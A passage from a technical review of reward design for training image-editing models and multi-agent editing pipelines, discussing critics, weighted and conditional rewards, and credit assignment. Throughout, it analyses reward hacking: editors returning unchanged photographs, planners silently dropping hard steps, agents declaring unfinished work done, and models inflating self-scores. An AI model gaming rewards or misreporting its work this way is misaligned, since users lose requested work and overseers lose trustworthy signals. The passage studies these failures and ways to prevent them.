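Li and colleagues say that weighted sums often collapse towards trivial solutions, but theirs didn't. Even the version with the 1–5 rating followed instructions better after training than before. Zhao and colleagues' editor did collapse under equal weights, so the risk of using a weighted sum evidently depends on the weights, the critic and the editor. The two projects differ in all three, and neither result shows which difference was decisive.

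### Adding another score

A developer who finds a flaw that the reward misses may want to add a score for it. The best evidence on this approach comes from text-to-image training. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with several rewards and, for each one, tracked measures that the reward did not include.

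Training the generator with a score that predicts human preference led to vivid, oversaturated pictures, with objects less faithful to the prompt. Training it with an object detector led to simple scenes centred on the requested object, with lower scores for visual appeal. Combining the two made training more stable and the gains more balanced, but the pictures remained oversaturated and unrealistic. Under every reward, including the combination, the generator produced distorted shapes, duplicated limbs and merged objects.

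The existing scores were poor at detecting these flaws. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, one with visible flaws and one without, and counted how often each score was higher for the clean image, with a tie counting as half. The results for eight existing scores ranged from 39% to 68%. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Adding scores together won't reveal a flaw that all of them miss.

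They therefore built a new score, ArtifactReward, from about 200 example images. It uses the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked, in automatically refined wording, whether a picture contains unrealistic flaws. It gave the clean image the higher score in 80% of pairs. Adding it to the human-preference reward raised realism on an outside benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. The benchmark's overall score improved for every reward they combined it with.

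An extra score can help a good deal if it detects something the others miss. These results don't show how long the benefit would last under further training, and the new score still gets a fifth of the pairs wrong. Developers also stop training early to limit the damage. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that this ends training before the collapse but doesn't address its cause.

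In image editing, a score for visual flaws can make copying more attractive, since an unchanged photograph would get full marks. With equal weights on execution, consistency and freedom from flaws, the copy earns 0.67. The rough edit from the first example, with 0.8 for freedom from flaws, earns 0.57. The copy's lead has doubled from 0.05 to 0.10. A builder can avoid this by putting the new score inside the brackets of the conditional reward, for example

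R = execution × (0.6 + 0.2 × consistency + 0.2 × freedom from flaws)

where the copy still earns nothing.

### When the execution score is almost always zero

A conditional reward provides no training signal when no candidate has made any part of the requested change, just as a strict gate provides none when every candidate fails. If each of 16 candidates has a 5% chance of scoring above zero, all of them score zero on 44% of requests. This is called a cold-start problem because training can't begin until the editor has some success.

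Zhao and colleagues started with an editor that was already good, so their results don't show how a conditional reward would work for an editor that rarely succeeds.

A weighted sum does provide a training signal on these requests, but it favors the unchanged image. Suppose 15 candidates try to remove the sign and fail, each with a consistency of 0.6, and the 16th is an unchanged copy of the photograph. With equal weights, the failures score 0.30 and the copy scores 0.50. Under group-relative training, the copy's advantage is +3.87, the highest a single candidate in a group of 16 can get. ARRO has a similar weakness. If all the candidates have the same number of missing changes, only unwanted changes distinguish them. Its filter removes training requests on which most candidates already succeed, but it keeps those on which all candidates fail equally and differ in unwanted changes, even though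 learning nothing from them would be better.

Adding a small constant to the execution score restores the signal, but it also restores the incentive to return the image unchanged. With 0.1 added, an unchanged photograph earns 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, while a failed attempt with a consistency of 0.5 earns 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Dividing a 1–5 score by 5 can cause the same problem by accident, because the lowest score becomes 0.2 instead of 0. Subtracting 1 first and then dividing by 4 avoids this.

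Making some success more likely is safer. The builder can begin with easier requests, or train the editor on good examples before reinforcement learning starts. A checklist of yes/no questions also helps, because it gives partial credit for removing the sign but not its bracket, whereas a gate that rejects an edit for any failed check would give none. But the blurred sign may also get partial credit, and if the editor can't do better, training will reinforce blurring.

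### Errors in the execution score

The conditional reward depends on the critic recognising that an image is unchanged. Suppose the critic mistakenly gives an unchanged photograph 2 out of 5 for execution, which converts to 0.25. Consistency is perfect, so the reward is the full 0.25. If a real attempt scores 0.9 when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, copying has the higher average reward whenever the editor succeeds less than 28% of the time. This is the same inequality as for pass/fail gates, except that the critic's average execution score for copies replaces the share of copies that pass.

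An error in the execution score changes the reward more than an equal error in the consistency score. An error of 0.25 in execution changes the reward by between 0.15 and 0.25, while the same error in consistency changes it by at most 0.10. A builder with a limited budget for improving the critic should therefore improve its execution scoring first.

To test this kind of reward with the probe set, the builder needs the average execution score for unchanged and nearly unchanged images instead of their pass rates, along with the average reward for real attempts at the same requests. The breakdown by edit type still matters, because a critic that reliably gives 0 to an untouched sign may give 0.25 to an untouched portrait when the request was for slightly smoother skin.

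## Rewarding each agent for what its step adds

A conditional reward scores the finished picture, but several agents usually help produce it. If they all receive the same reward, a pass also rewards any planner that proposed too little, any editor that barely changed the image and any tool call that had no effect. Credit assignment is the problem of working out what each agent contributed.

### What a shared pass hides

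Suppose the pipeline handles the shop sign in three steps. A removal tool removes the sign but leaves a smear, an editing model continues the bricks over the smear, and a sharpening tool runs at strength zero. On an invented scale from 0 to 1, the finished picture scores 0.9, and the gate passes anything above 0.8. A step's marginal contribution is the score of the full result minus the score of the same job without that step.

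| Step | Reward from a shared pass | Score without the step | Marginal contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the sign | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Continue the bricks | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Sharpen at strength zero | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The shared pass rewards the sharpening call as much as the removal, but useless calls won't necessarily spread. In the earlier group of eight attempts with six passes, each pass got an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73. If the sharpening call appears in four of those attempts and three of those four pass, its average advantage is (3 × 0.58 − 1.73)/4, or about zero. Training then neither encourages nor discourages the call, apart from luck in individual groups. If all eight attempts include the call, there is no attempt without it for comparison, so the call stays.

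An omission by the planner is more serious because it can raise the pass rate. Suppose the user wants the sign removed and the photograph straightened, and the editor succeeds at each task 75% of the time. If the critic checks the picture against the plan, the full plan passes 56% of the time and a plan that leaves out the straightening passes 75% of the time, so training favours the shorter plan. The critic should therefore check the picture against the user's original request, which the planner can't shorten.

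Marginal contributions can add up to too much or too little. Those in the table add up to 1.3, more than the whole picture is worth, because continuing the bricks helps only after the sign is removed. But if two tools would each remove the sign, leaving out either one changes nothing, so both get zero.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, fixes both problems by averaging a step's contribution over every possible order of the steps. If continuing the bricks adds nothing to the score while the sign is still up, removing the sign gets 0.7, continuing the bricks gets 0.2 and sharpening gets 0, for a total of 0.9. But the method needs a score for every subset of steps, so three steps take eight renders and ten take 1,024.

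A step that raises the critic's score without improving the picture still has a positive marginal contribution, so dividing the credit more carefully doesn't correct the critic's errors.

### Two rewards for a retouching agent

*Amateur-Friendly Conversational Image Editing Agent via Three Stages of Multitask Alignment* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents IEA, an agent that retouches photographs by adjusting up to 16 sliders, such as exposure, contrast and saturation. Its training reward depends partly on how useful each tool call is. Each training photograph comes with a version retouched by a human expert.

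Let D be the distance between two images, averaged over two standard measures of pixel difference. The likeness reward is

R_L = max(−1, [D(original, expert) − D(edited, expert)] / D(original, expert))

If the original is 0.20 away from the expert's version and the edit is 0.15 away, R_L is 0.25. A perfect match scores 1 and an unchanged photograph scores 0.

The usefulness reward tests each call by removing it and rendering the picture again:

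R_U = (number of calls whose removal increases D(edited, expert)) / (number of calls)

A slider set to zero gets no reward here, because removing it leaves the distance unchanged. The total reward is 0.7 × R_L + 0.3 × R_U. Checking six calls takes about two seconds at most, because the slider software needs only 50 to 300 milliseconds per image. With a generative editor, every removal would need another full edit.

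R_U records whether a call helped but not by how much, so an agent can be rewarded for leaving the image nearly unchanged. Suppose the expert brightened the photograph considerably and the agent moves the exposure slider by one unit, closing 2% of the gap. Its only call was useful, so its reward is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.31. Another agent makes four calls. When they go well, the picture gets 30% closer and three calls are useful, for a reward of 0.44. When they go badly, it ends up 10% further away with two useful calls, for a reward of 0.08. The one-unit edit has a higher average reward unless the four calls go well about two-thirds of the time. Scoring each call by how much the distance grows when it is removed would remove most of this advantage.

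R_U can also give no credit to calls that would help on their own. If an exposure call and a brightness call would each brighten the photograph by the right amount, using both makes it too bright. Removing either one brings the picture closer to the expert's version, so neither call counts as useful.

Zhu and colleagues trained IEA first on examples, then with reinforcement learning on these rewards, and finally on a large set of synthetic examples. They tested it on 2,568 editing samples.

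| Model | Distance to expert's version | R_L | R_U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.150 | −0.296 | −0.408 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (IEA before training) | 0.158 | −0.284 | −0.412 |
| IEA after the first stage | 0.134 | −0.219 | −0.104 |
| IEA after reinforcement learning | 0.111 | 0.027 | 0.332 |
| IEA after the third stage | 0.103 | 0.149 | 0.402 |

The negative values of R_U don't fit the published formula, which can't go below zero. The code may score an unhelpful call as −1, in which case an R_U of 0.402 would mean about 70% of calls were useful.

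When reinforcement learning began, leaving a photograph unchanged would have earned a likeness reward of 0, better than the −0.219 for IEA's typical edit. The agent evidently didn't learn to leave every photograph unchanged, since that would have earned 0 and it reached 0.149 by the end. The value of 0.027 straight after reinforcement learning is harder to interpret, because it could come from small edits or from a mixture of good and bad ones. The average size of the slider movements would help distinguish the two.

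Zhu and colleagues also train IEA to describe what a user wanted, given the images before and after an edit. In their scoring guide, a correct description gets 10, one that gets an important detail wrong gets −5, and "the user wants to make the image nicer" gets 0. An agent therefore scores higher on average with the vague description than with a specific guess if that guess is right less than a third of the time. There is no sign that IEA became vague, since its average score on this reward rose from 3.9 to 4.9 during reinforcement learning. But its word overlap with the reference descriptions fell from 0.222 to 0.196. That could be harmless rephrasing, which the reward deliberately allows, or IEA could be exploiting the scoring model a little.

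### Many retouches can be right

Closeness to one expert's version is a questionable target when a request has many good answers. Sundara Rajan and colleagues make this objection to a benchmark that compares edits with a single reference image. In one of their examples, the system adds a smiling person beside some doughnuts, as requested, but the edit scores lower on a similarity measure because the person's pose differs from the reference. A request for a "warm and comfortable atmosphere", which IEA is meant to handle, is at least as open-ended.

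The user study of IEA supports the objection. Fifty-six people ranked eight versions of each of 50 photographs, including the expert's version, by how well they followed the instruction. The supplement to Zhu and colleagues' paper adds scores from a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also rated the unedited originals.

| Version | R_L | People's average rank (1 is best) | Model judge's score out of 10 |
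| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert's retouch | 1.00 | 2.91 | 9.38 |
| GPT-Image-1 | −0.34 | 2.93 | 9.60 |
| IEA | 0.14 | 4.64 | 9.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.22 | 4.80 | 8.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.31 | 5.86 | 8.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.42 | 5.47 | 7.62 |
| Untouched original | 0 | Not ranked | 8.94 |

GPT-Image-1, which generates a new picture instead of moving sliders, produced results further from the expert's version than the untouched photograph was. People still ranked it almost level with the expert, so using R_L as a reward would have penalized edits that people liked. The ranking also suggests that training brought IEA's edits closer to the experts' more than it improved IEA's ability to follow instructions. Compared with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from, IEA gained 0.36 on R_L but only 0.16 of a place in the ranking for following instructions. It gained 0.86 of a place in the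 ranking for picture quality.

The last row is a good argument for having a reference anyway. The model judge gave untouched photographs 8.94 for following the instruction, even though its prompt told it to give 4 to 6 to a result "just like the original image". The untouched photographs outscored edits by GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the untrained Qwen model. When the judge instead rated similarity to the expert's version, the untouched photographs got 3.22, the lowest average in the comparison.

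So an expert's version helps catch trivial edits but is a poor guide to which nontrivial edit is best. One compromise is to use it to estimate how large a change the request calls for, then have a critic rank the edits that make a change of about that size. This requires an expert's version for every training request, which few builders have.

### Committing a step only if it helps

An agent can also test each step while it works and undo the ones that don't help. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Restore*, describe PreActIR, which repairs photographs that suffer from a mixture of faults such as haze, rain and noise. It has 33 restoration tools and works as follows:

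1. A prediction model estimates what each candidate tool would do to the picture, including the probability that it would help.
2. The agent runs only the tool with the best prediction.
3. A verifier looks at the images before and after. It accepts the step if its estimated probability of acceptance reaches a threshold, it predicts a gain in PSNR, and it predicts that SSIM will not fall by 0.005 or more. Both measure similarity to a clean version of the photograph. (SSIM compares structure.)
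4. If the verifier rejects the step, the agent rolls back to the earlier image and tries another tool.

The verifier has no access to the clean version, so it has to estimate these gains. An exact copy has a gain of zero, and a verifier that estimated gains accurately would reject it.

Zhang and colleagues checked the verifier on 160 damaged images for which they had clean versions. They compared the tool PreActIR chose first with the one chosen by a simpler routing rule, which identifies the main fault and picks the tool with the best record on that fault. The table leaves out choices that were neither helpful nor harmful.

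| Who chose the tool | Helpful choices accepted | Harmful choices accepted | Harmful share of all accepted choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing rule | 46 of 81 (57%) | 8 of 74 (11%) | 15% |
| PreActIR | 94 of 130 (72%) | 16 of 26 (62%) | 15% |

The same verifier had a false acceptance rate of 11% with the routing rule as planner and 62% with PreActIR. A builder who measured the verifier on the routing rule's mistakes would have badly overestimated how well it would catch PreActIR's. The harmful share of accepted steps is still the same for both planners because PreActIR makes far fewer harmful choices.

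The verifier and the prediction model both learned from records of what the tools did to damaged images, so they may well misjudge the same harmful steps as promising, even though they share no parameters and the prediction model doesn't learn from the verifier's decisions. This overlap would probably grow if the planner were also trained to get its steps accepted.

Retries made the committed results somewhat worse. With one tool call allowed, PreActIR committed a result for 110 of the 160 images. With four, it committed 25 more. The published harm rates imply that about 9 of those 25 were harmful, compared with about 14 of the first 110 (the verifier table gives 16). The numbers are small, but they fit the earlier argument that results accepted on later attempts are less reliable.

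The harm rate can also mislead, because it counts an image that the agent gave up on as harmless. Allowing only one call gave the lowest harm rate, 8.8%, largely because the agent then left 31% of images unchanged. An agent trained only to avoid harm could minimize its harm rate by never committing an edit.

These tests also gave PreActIR accurate information about which faults each image had. In a separate test, where it had to estimate the faults and used a different pool of tools, 42.5% of its first choices were harmful, compared with 16% in these tests. Under the favourable conditions, PreActIR needed 1.71 tool calls per image, against 2.97 for an agent that tried tools until the verifier accepted one, and its results were 0.92 dB closer to the clean versions.

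### What each pipeline trains

Developers of multi-agent editors usually train one agent at a time, so the others can't adapt to the reward. In *GMO-E²DIT*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to training the agents together, using a system that edits product images for online shops. One agent plans the edits, a separate editor carries them out, and the first agent then inspects the results.

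| System | Agent in training | What the training rewards or imitates | What stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageEdit-R1 | Planner | Agreement with annotated actions, subjects and goals | The agent that orders the steps, and the editor |
| From Plans to Pixels | Planner | Its own plans, without steps that scored poorly | Editing tools |
| From Plans to Pixels | Orchestrator, which picks tools and regions | The choices that a judge scored highest | Editing tools |
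| GMO-E²DIT | Agent that plans and inspects | Agreement with annotated plans, and a judge's assessment of its inspections | Editor |

ImageEdit-R1 avoids the shared verdict altogether. In that system, Zhao and colleagues score each list in a plan with F1, which combines precision (the share of listed items that are right) and recall (the share of right items that the planner listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

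If the annotation lists removing the sign and straightening the photograph, a planner that lists only the removal has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Its F1 is 0.67, so leaving out one of the two edits lowers its reward by a third.

Training the planner this way also improved the pictures, according to model judges. With the Qwen-Image-Edit editor, the average score was 8.39 out of 10 without the other agents, 7.66 with an untrained planner and 8.85 with a trained one. The lower score with the untrained planner shows that a poor plan can be worse than no plan. However, the method requires someone to annotate the right actions and goals for every training request.

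In *From Plans to Pixels*, Sundara Rajan and colleagues give each step its own score. They assume that the score for a whole editing run is roughly the sum of its steps' scores. They also assume that a step does about as well on the original photograph as on the partly edited one, so they can try every tool on the original and record the best score for each step. This saves a lot of computation and works well when the steps are independent, like changing a slogan and recolouring a background.

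This method works badly for steps that build on each other. "Continue the bricks where the sign hung" makes no sense while the sign is still there, so the step would score poorly on the original photograph, although it adds 0.4 in the three-step example. The method can also give full credit to two steps that cancel each other out.

Guo and colleagues separate the agent's two jobs. After each round, the agent decides whether the job is finished, should continue from the new image, or should roll back to the last safe one. A correct plan earns credit for the part of the agent's output that contains the plan. A stronger judge model looks at the edited image and scores the part that contains the decision. Declaring success on an unfinished picture carries a heavy penalty, which targets the planner that does little and claims to be done. If a correct declaration earned 1 and a wrong one cost 3,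 the agent would gain by declaring success only when it was more than 75% sure. (These values are only an illustration.)

The editor stays frozen throughout the last stage of training, even though Guo and colleagues call that stage joint. The stage raised instruction accuracy on requests with several edits from 7.97 to 8.14 out of 10 and left it almost unchanged on single edits.

### Planners that avoid difficult work

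A concrete plan can make an editor less likely to return the photograph almost unchanged. Sundara Rajan and colleagues gave the editor FLUX.1 Kontext broad requests, such as adapting an advertisement for business travellers, and it often changed very little. A model judge gave it 2.32 out of 5 for following instructions, 4.32 for preserving the original's identity and 3.53 for visual quality. When the same editor received concrete steps from an untrained planner, its score for following instructions rose to 3.33.

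Averaging the scores can mislead here too. The near-copies average 3.39 over the three scores, higher than the full trained system's 3.29, even though the trained system scores 4.20 for following instructions and people preferred its edits.

A planner that learns from results can also learn to leave out some steps. In From Plans to Pixels, it learns this from the deletion of low-scoring steps described earlier. The rule sensibly uses a step's best score across all tools and regions, so that the planner doesn't lose a step just because the orchestrator chose the wrong tool for it. Zhang and colleagues found that poor choices can account for a large part of a shortfall. On one group of badly damaged images, picking the best output from the same pool, using the clean versions as a guide, would have raised PSNR from 19.97 to 21.74 dB.

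The user still wants an edit after its step is deleted from the plan. If no tool can move a company's logo properly, a planner trained on shortened plans learns to leave the logo out of its plans. The remaining steps succeed more often, but the user gets an advertisement with the logo in the wrong place and no explanation. The deletion rule can also remove the brick repair, because that step appears useless when tested on the original photograph.

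The published evidence isn't enough to tell how much the plans narrowed. Sundara Rajan and colleagues report that the average best score per step rose from 4.17 to 4.31 after the deletions, but removing the lowest scores raises any average, so this would happen even if every deletion had harmed the plan. If the deleted steps had averaged 2, removing 6% of all steps would account for the entire rise.

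A better test could use the checklists that these researchers use to write their training plans. Each checklist states what a satisfactory edit must include. After the deletions, a builder could count the checklist items that no longer have a step and train the planner to report them as unsupported instead of silently dropping them.

The planner in Rubric-CEPR has more freedom because it proposes the edit as well as describing it. Thawkar and colleagues found that this freedom left mostly easy colour edits among the clean targets in the naive self-training loop described earlier. Their planner training therefore excludes proposals that always pass or never pass. Neither kind gives a training signal, and a proposal that always passes is probably too easy to teach the editor much.

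The training raised the rate of feasible targets by 62.4%. Before training, 12.5% of source images had a candidate that passed the gate, so an increase of that size would bring the figure to about 20%. This may well reflect clearer instructions and better specifications, but a change in the mix of edits could have a similar effect. Suppose colour changes pass 20% of the time and removals 5%, and the planner proposes equal numbers of each, for an overall rate of 12.5%. If the planner stops proposing removals, the rate rises to 20%, an increase of 60%, without any improvement at either task. Excluding proposals that always pass wouldn't prevent this, because the colour changes usually fail. A builder can check for this by comparing the pass rate within each type of edit before and after training, and can also fix the share of proposals that each type must have.

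### Refining a result or starting again

After a failed attempt, the pipeline can correct the latest image or return to the source. Xu and colleagues tested both approaches in EditAgent. Starting again from the source won 102 comparisons, refining one output won 28, and 14 were tied. A refinement starts with whatever damage the last attempt caused. In the sign example, an editor repairing its own smear no longer has the original bricks around the sign to work from.

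ImageEdit-R1 supports the same conclusion for requests with several parts. Zhao and colleagues tested FLUX.1 Kontext on 328 user requests. The editor scored 7.92 out of 10 when it received all the parts at once, and 6.47 when it received them one at a time and applied each to the previous result. They attribute the difference to errors that build up from one round to the next.

Working in rounds can still help if the agent can undo the bad ones. In a test of GMO-E²DIT, a single round scored 7.04 for instruction accuracy and 8.14 for preserving the background. A fixed number of rounds raised accuracy to 7.21 but lowered preservation to 8.08. When the agent could stop or roll back, both scores rose, to 7.29 and 8.42. Rollback helps the background more than the requested edit, which would be expected if its main benefit is discarding damage.

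Another option is to make several attempts at each step in parallel and have a verifier pick one. In From Plans to Pixels, going from one candidate per step to five raised the share of detailed requirements that the final picture met from 63.9% to 74.0%. A separate model did the scoring, so the gain isn't simply agreement between the verifier and the model that trained it.

Fresh and parallel attempts also make credit easier to assign. When several attempts start from the same image, differences in score come from the attempts themselves and the critic's noise. When the second attempt continues from the first, its score may also reflect what the first attempt did well or badly. A builder who refines images should therefore score each round by its gain over the image it started from. If only gains count, an agent could damage the picture in one round and earn credit for repairing it in the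 next. Subtracting losses prevents this, because the damage and the repair cancel out.

### Agents trained together

No published study appears to have trained several editing agents jointly on a pass/fail critic and counted the trivial edits that resulted. GMO-E²DIT comes closest, but its editor is frozen, its reward is more detailed than pass/fail, and its published comparisons don't count unchanged images. The claim that rewarding all the agents for a shared pass would lead the whole pipeline to make trivial edits is therefore an inference from results with single editors, mainly the one in *Trust Your Critic* that ended up copying its input.

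The inference could be wrong about where the problem would appear, because the planner might learn to drop difficult steps. The editor would then succeed more often at the remaining steps, so it would have less reason to make trivial edits or return the photograph untouched. The pass rate would rise and the number of unchanged images might fall, while the agents carried out less and less of what users had asked for. Counting trivial edits would miss this, so an experiment on joint training would also have to measure how much of each original request the finished picture fulfils.

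## Keeping the critic reliable while the editor learns

A critic's error rates depend on the edits it judges, and training changes those edits. Suppose the editor botches 100 attempts to remove the shop sign. In five of them it hides the sign under a flat brick-red patch, which the critic always passes. The critic rejects the other 95, so its false acceptance rate for botched attempts is 5%. Training reinforces the patches and discourages the other failures, so patches might grow to half of all botched attempts. The rate would then be 50% with the same critic, but a probe set built before training would still give 5%.

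PreActIR's verifier accepted a far larger share of one planner's harmful choices than of another's, even though neither planner had been trained against it. To keep the critic reliable as the editor's outputs shift during training, a builder can freeze the critic and restrain the editor, retrain the critic on the editor's current outputs, or train the two together.

### Freezing the critic

A frozen critic's main advantage is that its standard can't drift. Thawkar and colleagues contrast their frozen critic with self-rewarding systems, in which the judge changes along with the model it judges. A critic that learned from its own verdicts could accept a few blurred signs, learn that blurring is correct, and then accept more.

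However, a frozen critic can't learn to detect new shortcuts. Rubric-CEPR reduces this risk by limiting how much the editor can change. Training lasts only 400 steps and changes a small set of added weights, and a penalty keeps them near their starting values. The editor's score on the ImgEdit benchmark rose from 4.36 to 4.60, and the gain was almost the same in three runs. Object isolation, the focus of the run, improved from 3.41 to 4.26, and removals from 4.36 to 4.50. These results are good evidence for using a frozen critic in short, restrained training, but they provide little evidence about longer training.

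Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on the critic. *UniWorld-V2* (2025) uses a general-purpose vision-language model as a frozen critic, without extra training. The reward is the average of the possible scores from 0 to 5, weighted by the probability the critic assigns to each. If it assigns 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the reward is 4.4. After training with this reward, FLUX.1 Kontext's score on ImgEdit rose from 3.71 to 4.02 overall and from 3.09 to 3.91 on removals.

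A frozen critic can also become less useful because the editor improves. Suppose all eight attempts at a request succeed, and the critic gives seven of them 0.96 and one 0.97. The difference is probably noise, but group-relative training gives the 0.97 attempt the same advantage it would give the only attempt in a group to pass. *UniWorld-V2* therefore discards groups with a high average score and little spread. The filter would also discard a group of eight near-copies that the critic scored highly, so training would neither reinforce nor correct them.

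### What a better frozen critic gains

Two projects are named Edit-R1. One is the training method in *UniWorld-V2* (October 2025). The other is from *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (April 2026), in which Guo, Wu and colleagues trained a critic specifically for editing. For each request, the critic receives a list of principles covering what should change, what should stay and how good the picture should look. It checks the edit against each principle in writing before giving a score.

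This critic learned first from written assessments that another model had checked, then from about 10,000 pairs of edits for which people had stated a preference. In the second stage, the critic writes several assessments of each edit in a pair, each with a score. The reward for an assessment of the preferred edit is the fraction of the other edit's scores that its own score exceeds. If the preferred edit's scores are 8, 7, 7 and 5, and the other's are 6, 6, 4 and 3, the first three assessments get a reward of 1 each and the fourth gets 0.5. Training therefore discourages the reasoning that led to the 5.

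*EditScore* took a similar approach earlier, in September 2025. Both projects used their critics as rewards in reinforcement learning and scored the editors out of 10 on GEdit-Bench. The table shows some of the runs.

| Editor | Critic used as the reward | Following the instruction | Picture quality | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OmniGen2 | None (before training) | 6.72 | 7.20 | 6.28 |
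| OmniGen2 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.87 | 6.86 | 6.22 |
| OmniGen2 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 6.89 | 7.21 | 6.42 |
| OmniGen2 | EditScore-7B | 7.20 | 7.46 | 6.68 |
| FLUX.Kontext | None (before training) | 6.27 | 7.25 | 5.77 |
| FLUX.Kontext | 3B verifier, before preference training | 6.52 | 6.26 | 5.63 |
| FLUX.Kontext | 3B verifier, after it | 6.67 | 7.09 | 6.10 |
| FLUX.Kontext | 7B verifier, after it | 6.86 | 7.20 | 6.24 |

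A specialised critic with 7 billion parameters was more useful than a general-purpose one with 72 billion. Part of EditScore's advantage may come from averaging four scores per edit, which reduces random error. Averaging doesn't help with a blind spot, because the critic would miss the brick-red patch all four times.

In two of these runs, a weak critic left the editor with worse picture quality than before, although it followed instructions better. The editor that learned to copy under equal weights failed in the opposite way, because its picture quality rose while it hardly followed instructions. A builder who tracks only one of the two measures can miss one of these failures.

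A critic's accuracy on preference pairs only loosely predicts its value as a reward. Preference training raised the 3B verifier's accuracy from 69.3% to 72.0%, and the editor trained with it scored 0.47 higher. The same training raised the 7B verifier's accuracy from 75.4% to 82.2%, but its editor gained only 0.04. Like FIRM-Edit-8B, the preference-trained critics gave lower rewards during training, although their editors did better in evaluation.

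The spread of a critic's scores may matter too. *EditScore* compares a critic trained on labels from GPT-4.1 with one trained on labels from GPT-5. The two were equally accurate, but the GPT-4.1 version spread its scores more widely and produced a slightly better editor (6.38 against 6.29). The paper concludes that spread can matter more than label accuracy, but such a small difference is weak evidence for that. Stretching the whole scale can't help by itself, because group-relative training divides the stretch out again. A wider spread helps only if it separates good edits from bad ones by more than the critic's noise.

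The two projects' results aren't directly comparable because their scores for the same untrained editor differ. With EditScore as the reward, FLUX.Kontext went from 6.15 to 6.87, but Guo, Wu and colleagues measured the untrained editor at 5.77. That difference of 0.38 is almost as large as the gain Guo, Wu and colleagues report. A strong editor also has less room to improve, and their method raised Qwen-Image-Edit only from 7.45 to 7.50. People preferred their trained FLUX.Kontext to the original, so its larger gain probably reflects real improvement.

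### Retraining the critic on the editor's current outputs

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *RETOUCHIQ* that a critic can do well on its training examples and still misjudge the editor's work. Their agent retouches photographs by choosing settings in Adobe Lightroom. The critic learns from pairs of edits in which the better one is a real user's retouch. At first, the researchers made the worse one by having a language model omit or misadjust some of the user's important settings.

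These artificially worsened edits were poor training examples because they were too simple. Many differed from the user's version only in exposure or colour temperature, whereas the agent's own edits combined many adjustments. A critic trained on them gets plenty of practice at spotting a photograph that is too dark, but little at spotting one where the contrast, shadows and greens are each plausible yet look harsh together.

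The researchers therefore alternate between the two models:

1. They train the critic on 10,000 artificially worsened edits.
2. They train the agent, using the critic's scores as the reward.
3. They run the agent on new photographs and train the critic to score the user's retouch above the agent's. This stage adds 5,000 examples.
4. They return to the second step with the updated critic.

Wu and colleagues compared the retrained critic with an untrained one and with one trained only on artificially worsened edits. The retrained critic was best at ranking the agent's real outputs below the users' retouches, and the agent trained with it performed best. They plot results for all three critics but tabulate only the complete system, which uses the retrained one. On quality edits, the complete system scored 7.51 out of 10, compared with 6.69 before reinforcement learning and 6.87 with a reward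 for closeness to the user's version. On local retouching, the same three scores were 6.65, 6.40 and 6.51. These gains combine the effects of a learned critic and retraining, so they don't show how much retraining alone contributed. The model that gave the scores had also prepared the critic's training data. An independent measure, the pixel distance to the user's version, improved for quality edits (35.0 to 31.4) but worsened slightly for local ones (26.4 to 27.0).

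Retraining the critic is useful when the agent has begun to produce trivial edits. If the agent starts returning photographs unchanged, those photographs enter the next training batch as the worse edit in each pair, and the critic learns to score them lower.

The method assumes that the agent's edit is always worse than the user's. This is reasonable early on, but it conflicts with the researchers' argument that a request can have many equally good answers. Once the agent's edits are sometimes as good as the user's, some pairs have the wrong order. The critic may then learn to recognise the agent's style and penalise it, whatever the quality. Guo, Wu and colleagues avoided this in their preference data by letting people mark two edits as equal and leaving those pairs out.

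Retraining the critic also changes what its scores mean. This critic is rewarded for ranking two edits correctly, so scoring them 4 and 3 earns the same reward as scoring them 3 and 2. A gate that passes edits at 4 or above may therefore become unintentionally stricter or more lenient after each update. After each retraining, the builder should rerun the probe set and reset the threshold.

### Training the editor and the evaluator together

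In *JarvisEvo*, one model does both jobs, and training improves them in two linked loops. It starts from supervised training on 110,000 editing examples and 40,000 evaluation examples. The joint stage then works as follows:

1. The model reasons about a request, applies Lightroom tools, looks at the result and finally scores its own work out of 5.
2. It makes four attempts per request. Each attempt earns the share of the other three that it outscored, plus points for correct format and valid tool settings.
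3. Training adjusts the reasoning and the tool calls but skips the text of the self-evaluation. The researchers call this selective loss masking.
4. In the second loop, the same model scores edits that already have labels. It earns more the closer it gets to the label.

The third step stops the most direct form of cheating. Without it, attempts in which the model gave itself a 4.9 would tend to win, and training would make the model more likely to write "4.9" whatever the picture looked like. Masking isn't enough on its own, because editing and scoring share the same weights, so training the editor can still shift the scores.

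The fourth step counteracts that drift. Its main reward is

exp(−½ × (error / 0.5)²)

where the error is the distance from the label on the 5-point scale. A score that is off by 0.5 earns 0.61, and one that is off by 1 earns 0.14. A model that gave everything top marks would earn almost nothing on bad edits.

Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the scores and explanations in these labels, although the paper describes them as human-annotated. Gemini then filtered the samples, and three people checked the ones that remained. The labelled edits come from a dataset assembled beforehand, not from the agent's latest attempts. The evaluator therefore keeps learning, but its training data doesn't change as the editor finds new shortcuts. This helps keep the scoring standard stable, much as freezing the evaluator does.

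The table compares training versions. Distance is the average pixel difference from a reference edit, so lower is better. The overall score is out of 10.

| Training | Distance | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised training only | 9.97 | 8.26 |
| Full joint training | 8.25 | 8.54 |
| Without the evaluator loop | 12.43 | 7.78 |
| Without masking | 14.35 | 7.40 |
| Without either | 17.51 | 7.25 |
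| Gemini-2.5-Pro as outside critic | 10.01 | 8.14 |

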